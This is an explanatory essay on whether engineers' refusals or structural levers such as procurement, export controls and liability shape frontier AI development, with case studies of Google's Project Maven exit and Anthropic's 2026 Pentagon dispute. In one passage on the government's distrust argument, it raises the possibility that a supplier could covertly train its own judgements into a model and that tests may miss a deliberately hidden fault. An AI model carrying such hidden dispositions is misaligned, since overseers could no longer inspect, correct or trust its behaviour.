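# Whether engineers' refusals or structural levers shape AI development

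## What refusals and structural levers are, and how to tell whether one worked

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2018, some of their workers have tried to change what the companies build, how fast they build it and who can use it by turning down projects, resigning, warning the public and signing open letters. Governments, customers and courts have put pressure on the same companies from outside through limits on chip sales, conditions in purchasing contracts and legal liability for harm. People who want to change AI development have limited time, and perhaps one career, to spend on it, so it matters which of these pressures changes anything, and the attention each one gets is a poor guide to that.

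### What a frontier AI company needs

A company at the frontier depends on skilled people, computing power, money, customers and legal permission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, gives a detailed public account of that dependence. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), under headings that cover all five needs.

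Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models, costs the most. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *The finances of AI*, a set of data pages from the research group Epoch AI. Export controls on chips can limit access to compute because so few firms make the chips.

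Money is a less obvious source of leverage at the moment. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, but he also puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Customers have to cover the difference. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its promised spending; its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Because the company needs revenue, a large buyer that attaches conditions to its purchases has some leverage. Governments can attach such conditions through procurement, meaning their own purchasing and the terms they write into contracts.

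Legal permission covers licences, bans and safety rules. It also covers liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused. A company that faces liability is still free to release a model, but the release may cost it more.

An engineer who declines a project or quits puts pressure on a company from inside by withholding skilled work. An open letter doesn't withhold any work, so its force depends on what managers think might follow, such as resignations, lost customers or a new law.

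### Refusal, exit, voice and structural levers

A refusal is a decision not to do particular work or accept particular terms, such as when a worker turns down an assignment or a company turns down a contract. When a company refuses a government customer, the government goes without what the company would have provided, and a competitor may replace the company.

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguished two ways of responding to an organisation one objects to: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means staying and trying to fix the problem, usually by complaining. A worker who declines one project but keeps the job is using voice, backed by withholding some labour. Turning down a job offer on principle is a form of exit, even though the person never joined.

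Hirschman wrote that most emigrants to America had no thought of improving the communities they left, and that any effect their leaving had there was a side effect. An engineer who moves quietly to a better-paid job is in much the same position. But Hirschman thought that people who withdraw from society as conspicuously as possible come closer to voice, because onlookers take the display as an attempt to influence them. An engineer who resigns with a public letter belongs in this group.

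Exit and voice can strengthen or weaken each other. Managers listen more to staff who could plausibly leave, but each departure leaves one fewer person to complain. Hirschman worried most about cases such as the Nigerian railways and public schools, where exit achieved nothing and voice "was fatally weakened" because the most quality-conscious customers, or the most valuable members, had gone. The same could happen at an AI company if the employees most concerned about safety resign and the company carries on. It would have lost its internal critics, and the resignations may have left things slightly worse, so a fair test of exit has to allow for that outcome.

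Some companies give employees a formal say in decisions. Anthropic planned to issue its employees a class of stock that votes "only on certain limited matters". The founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally, while an independent trust elects most of the board. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which gives employees a real but narrow role.

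A structural lever changes what all or many developers can do or find profitable, regardless of who works for them. The main examples are chip controls, purchasing rules and liability. Structural levers reach more companies than refusals do. A liability rule, for example, applies to every company under the same courts, while a resignation at one company leaves its rivals unaffected. But the rule doesn't apply abroad, and officials, legislators or judges have to put it in place. Workers sometimes persuade them to do so by speaking out, so the two kinds of pressure are not strict alternatives.

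### The view from 2020

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), written at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was an early attempt to explain why AI workers had been winning. Belfield surveyed the years 2013 to 2019 and found a good deal of activism.

A campaign against autonomous weapons began in early 2013, and researchers helped it get the subject onto the agenda of a UN weapons convention by the end of that year. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers later signed a letter of concern. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean technical university, over a centre it had set up with an arms company, and the university soon stated that it would not work on autonomous weapons. On ethics and safety, Belfield counted open letters, the Asilomar principles of 2017, several new research institutes and contributions to more than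 30 national and international AI strategies. The prominent case inside companies was Google, which decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after about 3,000 employees protested. Later that year, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment, which contributed to the end of forced arbitration for full-time staff.

Belfield explained these results through two frameworks. One treats AI researchers as an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works and want the same policies. Nuclear scientists and strategists played this role in the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences. Such communities tend to persuade when an issue is new and uncertain, and when they have access to decision-makers, join the debate before its terms are fixed, and are more united than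 their opponents. Belfield judged that AI researchers met these conditions in 2020, but noted that they had not obtained a ban on autonomous weapons or stopped military AI research.

The other framework treats AI specialists as workers bargaining with employers. Workers have bargaining power when they can make a dispute damaging enough that the employer would rather concede, and can bear the damage to themselves. AI specialists had a lot of this power. Companies were paying $300,000 to $500,000 a year to people with little or no industry experience, replacements were hard to find, and a consumer business like Google had a public reputation to protect. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers generally. But few AI specialists belonged to unions, and confidentiality agreements limited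 what they could say even after they left.

Belfield attributed the successes to a coherent shared culture and scarce talent, but he was cautious about whether either would last. Universities were training more people, and a larger workforce that had not met at the same small conferences might be less united. Companies might also move from research to more routine implementation, which needs skills that are less rare. He considered only human substitutes, not AI systems, which now do a measurable share of the research at the leading companies.

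Belfield's argument has a weakness even on 2020's evidence. Employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote open letters in 2018 against work for the US immigration and border agencies, and Belfield could report no clear success there, although tech workers at those companies were, like AI researchers, well paid and hard to replace. One could answer that the people who objected were less specialised than AI researchers, or that the contracts mattered more to management, but then those other factors explain much of the difference. Many of the listed successes are also agenda items, principles and new institutes, which a company can accept without giving up much. Belfield wanted to explain the successes and did not set out to test whether each would have happened without the activism.

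### "If I don't, someone else will"

The standard objection to refusing work is that someone else will do it. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers with social impact, used to make the same point about doing good. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had not taken the job, someone else probably would have, so the surgeon's counterfactual effect (the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise) is smaller than 100 lives.

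The article is mostly a correction and an apology. The argument shows only that the effect is smaller than it looks. Even at half the size, a great harm is still serious and should not be dismissed. An employer may be unable to fill a skilled post at the same salary, or may have to hire a clearly worse candidate. Hiring a replacement also takes a worker from another organisation. The article adds that, on most non-consequentialist theories, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway. A refusal can be right on such grounds and still change nothing, so it helps to judge whether it was right separately from whether it worked.

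80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) uses supply and demand to estimate how much replaceability reduces one person's effect. When one more person joins a labour market, pay dips very slightly, some employers hire a little more and some workers go elsewhere. On average the newcomer adds between zero and one job, or half a job if employers and workers respond equally strongly to the change in pay. A refusal has the reverse effect, removing between zero and one job on average.

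Suppose that a share *s* of the qualified people withdraw. Employers start to compete for those who remain, and pay rises. Let *η* (eta) be the percentage by which employers cut hiring when pay goes up 1%, and let *ε* (epsilon) be the percentage by which the supply of willing outsiders grows. Pay settles where the two sides meet again, about *s*/(*η* + *ε*) higher than before, and so

fall in employment ≈ *s* × *η*/(*η* + *ε*).

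The effect on the company's output depends on how much of the work people do. The usual simple model is the Cobb-Douglas function, *Y* = *A* × *L*^*α* × *K*^(1−*α*), in which *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is everything else (here mainly compute), *A* is general productivity and *α* is labour's weight. If labour falls 1%, output falls about *α*%. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies the same function to AI research, but uses *α* for the weight of capital. With the other inputs held constant, a company hires until the last worker adds just what that worker costs, so the function also implies that *η* = 1/(1 − *α*).

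In this example, 5% of the qualified people withdraw. The middle rows of the table, where *ε* = 1, are the main case. The other rows show what happens if no outsiders respond to higher pay or if many do.

| Labour's weight (*α*) | Outsiders' response (*ε*) | Fall in staff | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
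| 0.2 | 1 | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.2% | 0.2% |

With *α* = 0.5 and *ε* = 1, the company ends up replacing about one of every three people who withdraw, so "someone else will" is about one-third true. Lowering *α* to 0.2, as when AI does more of the work, has little effect on the number of staff but cuts the loss of output by about two-thirds, because each missing person contributed less.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *ε* for frontier AI researchers, and 80,000 Hours found that economists know little about such responses in any single industry. Company spending provides a rough check on *α*, because labour's weight in this kind of model equals its share of costs. Based on Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and at most $2.9 billion on staff, so labour made up no more than 41% of the two combined. The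 same calculation gives about 25% for Minimax and 28% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers. All these figures include staff who do no research. A weight of 0.5 therefore looks high for today's companies, and 0.2 looks somewhat low.

Cobb-Douglas lies between a world in which compute can easily replace researchers and one in which each is useless without the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between the two, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The elasticity is zero when neither input can replace the other, 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case, and higher when they replace each other easily. The basic version of the model gave 2.58. A version that counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can run gave −0.10, in effect zero. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations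 and rough figures for several inputs, and they don't claim to know which version is right.

At 2.58, with labour at half of costs and *ε* = 1, a company responds to refusals by making do with fewer people, so staff fall 4.2% and output falls 2.1%. Near zero, it cannot make do with fewer people, so it raises pay by about 5% and replaces nearly all the staff it lost with outside hires. The refusal then hardly slows progress, and a company with $131 billion in hand can afford the higher pay. A shortage of people to hire at any salary would hurt it.

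The model leaves out several relevant factors. It treats qualified people as interchangeable, but a few may know how to do something that hardly anyone else can. 80,000 Hours suggested that in highly specialised jobs, one more or one fewer available worker changes the number employed by close to one. The model also counts departures individually, but a team that leaves together takes its working knowledge with it and may set up a competitor. Even if the jobs are filled again, a public refusal can damage a company's reputation with recruits and customers, and a person who leaves may disclose information that leads to a lawsuit or a new law.

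A small loss of output can also be enough to win, because managers weigh the loss from a refusal against the loss from giving in. A threatened loss of 1.7% is a good reason to drop a contract worth a fraction of a percent of revenue, but far too small a reason to stop building frontier models. Under this model of bargaining, workers have a much better chance of winning small demands, so we would expect their victories to be narrow.

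### Five questions for any case

The same test can serve for a resignation, an open letter or a chip control:

1. What did the people applying the pressure demand?
2. What changed?
3. Would it have changed anyway?
4. Did the work move elsewhere?
5. How long did the change last?

A clear record of the demand matters because people tend to redefine success afterwards. If employees ask a company to leave military work altogether and it lets one contract lapse, that is a partial result, however newspapers describe it. "What changed" should refer to conduct, such as ending a contract, delaying a model or putting a rule into force. A statement of principles counts only to the extent that it affects later decisions. Asking whether the work moved extends the replaceability question from people to companies and countries, since a project that one developer drops may go to a rival within weeks. It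 can take years to judge whether a change lasted, because a company can concede while attention is high and reverse the decision later.

The hard question is whether the change would have happened anyway, and timing alone cannot settle it. If a protest in April is followed by a concession in June, the protest may have caused the concession, but a scandal in March could equally have caused both. Managers may also have already planned to drop the project and found it convenient to be seen listening. People tend to protest when they sense that a decision is still open, so protests would tend to come before changes even if they had no effect. Structural levers have the same problem. If a country's AI developers fall behind after a chip control takes effect, they may have been falling behind already, or been short of something other than chips.

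The KAIST boycott may well have been an achievement, as Belfield lists it, but the sequence of events doesn't establish that. The researchers objected to work on autonomous weapons, and the university said it would do none. Belfield writes that KAIST "clarified" its position, which could mean that the university gave up a plan or that it never had one. The arms company could also have taken such work to another laboratory.

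Better evidence exists in some cases. Internal documents or testimony may record why managers made a decision, and a similar company that faced no protest offers a comparison. A concession is also some evidence of influence if it was expensive, if it matched the specific demand and not just the general mood, or if managers reversed it once the pressure eased. Observers can also underestimate the influence of refusals. Workers never have to carry out a threat that succeeds, and managers who expect a revolt may drop a project before anyone outside hears of it, so some of the most effective refusals probably left no public record.

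## Google and Project Maven in 2018

People who argue that AI workers can change what their employer does usually cite Project Maven. Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and thousands of its employees objected. Within three months of the first news report, the company told staff that it would not renew the contract. The project continued with other companies, and the US military used the project's software in the 2026 war with Iran. Leaked emails, managers' remarks to staff and a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson allow a more detailed check of the protest's effects than is possible in most such cases.

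### What the Pentagon wanted and what Google supplied

By 2017 the US military's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, approved Project Maven so that computer vision, software that picks out objects in images, could review the footage first. According to a Pentagon account in Geographical Imaginations' *Google eyes*, the initial goal was to detect objects in as many as 38 categories.

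Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted Google above all. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor got no response from DeepMind and failed to interest Google Brain, both AI research labs under Google's parent company. Google Cloud was looking for customers and agreed. Cukor hoped it would provide algorithms to identify what the drones were filming and a "Google Earth for war", a digital map that would show an operator what the AI had found and where. In September 2017, Google won an 18-month contract, which it held through another firm, ECS Federal. The Intercept reported that Google had used this arrangement to conceal its role.

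A Google spokeswoman described a more modest role, saying that the company was providing interfaces to TensorFlow, its machine-learning toolkit, to help identify objects in unclassified data, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test*. TensorFlow is open-source, so the military could have kept using it without Google's involvement. If Google had supplied nothing else, its refusal could hardly have mattered to the Pentagon. But internal emails that the news site Gizmodo reviewed showed Google and its partners working extensively on algorithms for a system that "could surveil entire cities", Business Insider reported.

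Google also said that the software only flagged images for a person to review. This was accurate but incomplete. Cukor already envisioned a map on which an operator could click a white dot, get its coordinates and attack it. Manson later reported that the project had also been trying from the beginning to put AI on the drones. The employees' worries about where the work would lead were better founded than the company's statements suggested.

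### The protest

News of the contract spread on an internal mailing list in late February 2018. Conger and Cameron (2018) made it public on 6 March in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*.

In April more than 3,100 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the number soon reached about 4,000. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote (quoted in The Washington Times, 2018). They asked Google to cancel Maven, and to draft, publicise and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". In a separate petition, the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, called on IBM and Amazon to refuse Defense Department work too. By the start of June, more than 700 academics had signed another letter asking Google to end the contract, promise not to develop military technology, and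 keep the personal data it collects out of military use.

Management defended the contract at first. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, spoke up for it at a staff meeting and then helped host several debates between supporters and opponents of Maven. She said the contract was worth only $9 million. Managers had also promised news of an ethics policy within a few weeks, but none had come by mid-May.

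About a dozen people resigned. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work, while others wanted no military work at all. Several said that executives had stopped listening. One had realised that they could no longer recommend Google in good faith, and asked why they were still there. In Hirschman's terms, they had tried voice and moved to exit, but they left as visibly as they could. Many wrote about why they were leaving, and colleagues circulated their accounts in an internal document.

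On 31 May The Intercept revealed that Google had expected Maven to grow to $250 million a year. The next morning, at Google Cloud's weekly staff meeting, Greene announced that the contract would end in March 2019 with no follow-on.

### Why Google gave way

Three people told Gizmodo that Greene also said at that meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today. They said she added that Google had made the original decision when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduced the report. The account is second-hand, and Google gave no public explanation at the time, but a manager's own explanation to her staff is much better evidence of motive than the order of events.

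Her remark doesn't explain why the backlash hurt Google so much. A dozen resignations could not have disrupted a company of about 80,000 people, as Business Insider pointed out. But the 4,000 signatures came from about 5% of the workforce, and managers could not know how many of those people would leave. Belfield's explanation that AI specialists were scarce and expensive helps show why this mattered. If losing an employee cost Google about $300,000, the low end of the salaries he cites, 30 departures would have cancelled out a $9 million contract, and a dozen people had already left. Even if the contract had been worth $250 million a year, about 830 departures a year, or one signatory in five, would have cancelled it out. The break-even number may have been higher, since not all the signatories were AI specialists and losing the others may have cost less, but counting profit instead of revenue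 would lower it. Google could therefore have judged Maven a bad deal without expecting a mass walkout.

Publicity probably mattered at least as much. Kate Conger of Gizmodo told PBS News Hour that when executives discussed taking on the project, their emails focused much more on how the public would see it than on whether it was right. Someone inside the company then leaked documents and emails to reporters, and each new story made the small contract look worse. A company that sold mainly to other businesses or governments would have had less to fear from such coverage.

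Organising was also unusually easy at Google. The company had long encouraged staff to challenge product decisions, and its mailing lists and internal social network let objections spread quickly. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says Google later closed the network and many of the lists. The closures suggest managers thought these tools had made a difference.

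Google had more at stake than the $9 million figure suggests. Executives had seen Maven as a way into much bigger defence contracts, so a promise to leave military work altogether would have been expensive. Greene made no such promise. She let one contract expire, which was close to the smallest concession that might have calmed the staff.

### What the staff won, and what they did not

Google completed the contract that employees had asked it to cancel. The company kept working on Maven for another nine months, and the military used Google's algorithms in Afghanistan during that time.

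The employees' letter had also asked for a ban on warfare technology of any kind, and this demand produced a narrower written policy. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) summarises the AI principles that Google published on 7 June 2018. Google promised not to pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm, technologies that "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. But the company would continue to work with governments and militaries in other ways. The principles could arguably permit or prohibit software that helps an analyst label drone footage, depending on how directly one thinks it leads to a strike.

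Tyler Breisacher, a software engineer who left Google on 20 April after more than six years, had worried that the company would leave itself room in its principles. He told Business Insider that the outcome was the best one for this particular contract, but that he wouldn't celebrate until he had seen the principles. He was encouraged that employees had turned out to have power, and he hoped that people at Microsoft and Amazon would notice.

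In a 2019 email obtained by The Intercept, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that an unnamed company would take over the Maven work and run part of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, but not on its AI services. He added that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. That November Walker shared a stage with General Jack Shanahan, who had directed Maven, and said that leaving it had been a decision about "a discrete contract". FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven was a 'little bit of a canary'* reports his frustration that people doubted Google's commitment to national defence.

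The AI principles may also have influenced Google's decision in October 2018 to withdraw from bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion contract to house Pentagon data. Gizmodo had named Google as one of the leading contenders. According to Fortune (2018), Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and that it objected to the Pentagon's plan to choose a single winner. If the first reason was the real one, the protest led Google to give up a chance at a contract about a thousand times the size of Maven. The second was an ordinary commercial objection that other bidders shared, and Google would have had it without any protest. It is unclear from Google's statement how much each reason mattered. The Pentagon chose Microsoft, Amazon sued, and the deal collapsed and was replaced by a contract that more than one company could share.

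In February 2025, Google revised the principles and removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website after six years and eight months.

### The project after Google

Other companies quickly took on the work. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the Maven team kept Google's algorithms after the contract ended and had a different company maintain them. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* describes contracts, found by the researcher Jack Poulson, under which Microsoft and Amazon also took on Maven work. Clarifai, a New York start-up, was on the project from early on. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson recounts that several Clarifai employees also decided they were not comfortable with the work, but the company's leaders stayed.

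Replacing the map took more effort. After Google declined to renew, Cukor rang Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan, and flew out to pitch the idea. Palantir hesitated because it wanted to analyse the data, not just build a display. It then spent six months on a pilot, competing with several other firms, some of which dropped out. Its version became the Maven Smart System. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". Google's staff had unintentionally helped a defence contractor that was much keener on the work than Google had been.

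The new system spread slowly at first, then very quickly. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find possible targets and pass their locations to Ukrainian forces, sending as many as 267 in a day. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, when the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. In March 2026 the Pentagon moved to make it a permanent programme with its own budget line.

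On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. O'Connor's (2026) *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total passed 13,000 within 38 days, according to a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS calls the first day's figure a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven existed. Manson told Hendrix, however, that the number of strikes was not necessarily due to AI. She also said that the military had confirmed using AI tools in Iran without naming Maven, though her own reporting established that Maven was among them.

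One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

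### Whether the exit delayed Maven

The refusal at Google didn't stop Maven, but at least one member of the Maven team thinks it slowed the project down. During the US withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. The operation did not use Maven. He wrote afterwards that the civilians would have lived if Maven's AI had reached military drone feeds sooner, and he blamed Google's resistance for the delay.

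The rest of the record gives him limited support. Maven expanded to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest. Shanahan said in 2019 that the team "got products we were very pleased with" from Google, and the Pentagon kept Google's algorithms after the company left. The one clear interruption came in early 2020, when Apple bought the firm that was maintaining the algorithms and stopped the work. That would not have happened if Google had still been maintaining them, so the protest contributed indirectly to the interruption.

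Maven also faced obstacles unrelated to Google's exit. The first algorithms that the military sent to Somalia, at the end of 2017, flickered on and off, and special operators soon stopped using them because they were so distracting. Even after improvements, more than half the detections were wrong. The software was hard to connect to older military systems, and many potential users did not want it. Manson describes the technology as "extremely shonky for years after that".

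The strongest argument that Google's departure delayed Maven concerns the map, which Cukor had counted on Google to build. He had to find another company, persuade it and run a competition. But he began working with Palantir in 2018, while Google was still under contract, and the pilot took six months. These dates fit a delay of months better than one of years, though nobody has measured it. Cukor also saw Palantir as the best company for the job, so the switch may have given him a better product than Google Cloud would have built.

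People also disagree about whether a delay would have been good. Robert Work criticised Google's exit in The Washington Times (2018), asking what would follow if the technology saved 500 American lives. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early algorithms reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm there rose after their introduction, though the rise may have had other causes. Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State, when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

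### The five questions

1. **What did they demand?** The employees wanted Google to cancel Maven and to rule out warfare technology for good. Some activists wanted the whole industry to refuse such work.

2. **What changed?** Google let the contract lapse and adopted a narrower policy than the one they had asked for. That policy was at least part of its stated reason for skipping JEDI, so it was more than a statement of principle.

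3. **Would it have changed anyway?** Probably not, in the case of the contract. Google had expected Maven to grow, its cloud chief had defended it in front of staff, and she reportedly gave the backlash as the reason for dropping it. The AI principles are less clear. When the news broke in March, a spokesperson said that Google was already drafting "policies and safeguards" for machine learning, so some document would likely have appeared without the letter. A pledge on weapons, within a week of Greene's announcement, looks much more like a response to the protest. For JEDI the commercial objection may have been enough.

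4. **Did the work move elsewhere?** Yes, and some of it continued on Google's own algorithms and servers. Outsiders also found it harder to follow, because Maven became exempt from freedom-of-information requests not long after the controversy.

5. **How long did the change last?** Google's departure from Maven held, but its pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted until February 2025. In 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, over the objections of hundreds of employees.

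## Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

At Google in 2018, employees refused and their managers gave way on one contract. In 2026, Anthropic's own managers refused to let the US military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for anything lawful. When the talks failed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the defence secretary), then issued a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a supplier is a security risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work. No American company had received one before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

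### How a government buyer shapes AI

A government can set conditions on AI through procurement, without passing a law. It chooses among suppliers, so each has a reason to accept the conditions before a rival does. It can also exclude a supplier, which may cost that supplier far more than the lost contract, because many firms build AI models into products they sell to the government and would have to remove the excluded model.

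By 2026 the Pentagon had several AI suppliers to choose from. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to build military prototypes, and those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks (The Intercept, 2026). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company took in almost that much every day in the third quarter of 2026, so the contract alone gave the Pentagon little leverage over the company.

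On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, including uses the developer would otherwise prohibit. A company could avoid this structural lever only by giving up AI sales to the Pentagon.

### From two limits to a ban

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened, mostly from undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits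 and could not see how the military used the model. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

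Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply what the government needs, and take Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

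Trump announced his ban at 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This was by far the most dangerous measure, because Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all do business with the Pentagon. Taken literally, his statement would have cut Anthropic off from leading sellers of chips and data-centre capacity, so a dispute over one contract could have left the company without compute.

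The formal letter, dated 3 March, was narrower. It excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) assured customers that the letter restricted the use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that other work for the same companies could continue. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days.

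On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

### The case for each side

The government's main argument is that the elected president, Congress and the courts should decide what the military may do, rather than Amodei, whom nobody elected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, people who think the law permits too much surveillance should persuade Congress to change it, and a supplier should not be able to impose stricter limits by contract.

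According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone, and the problem would get worse if every supplier set different limits. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor the military depends on creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses.

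The government also said it could no longer trust Anthropic. Nobody can fully inspect how a large model arrives at its outputs, so a supplier that objected to the military's plans could train its own moral and policy judgements into the next version, and the Pentagon might not notice.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's two limits on different grounds. On weapons, he argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations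 without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. "Any lawful use" would therefore permit much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. Amodei added that, as far as the company knew, the two limits had never held up the military's use of Claude, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic knows how its models fail, which gives its view on weapons some weight. It has no similar expertise on how much surveillance a democracy should allow. But a company doesn't need special authority to decline a sale, and Thayer agrees that it may turn down the government's business. The government's arguments are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, but much weaker reasons to stop the Treasury from using Claude or a defence contractor from using it on unrelated work.

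The argument from trust would apply equally to a supplier that signed the clause but privately objected to it. The government also conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before the military uses it, although a test may miss a deliberately hidden fault.

### OpenAI's deal and the reaction to it

OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic's stand hours earlier (Fortune, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI also accepted any lawful use. Nolan reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had done the same by early May, and that Google did so despite objections from some of its staff.

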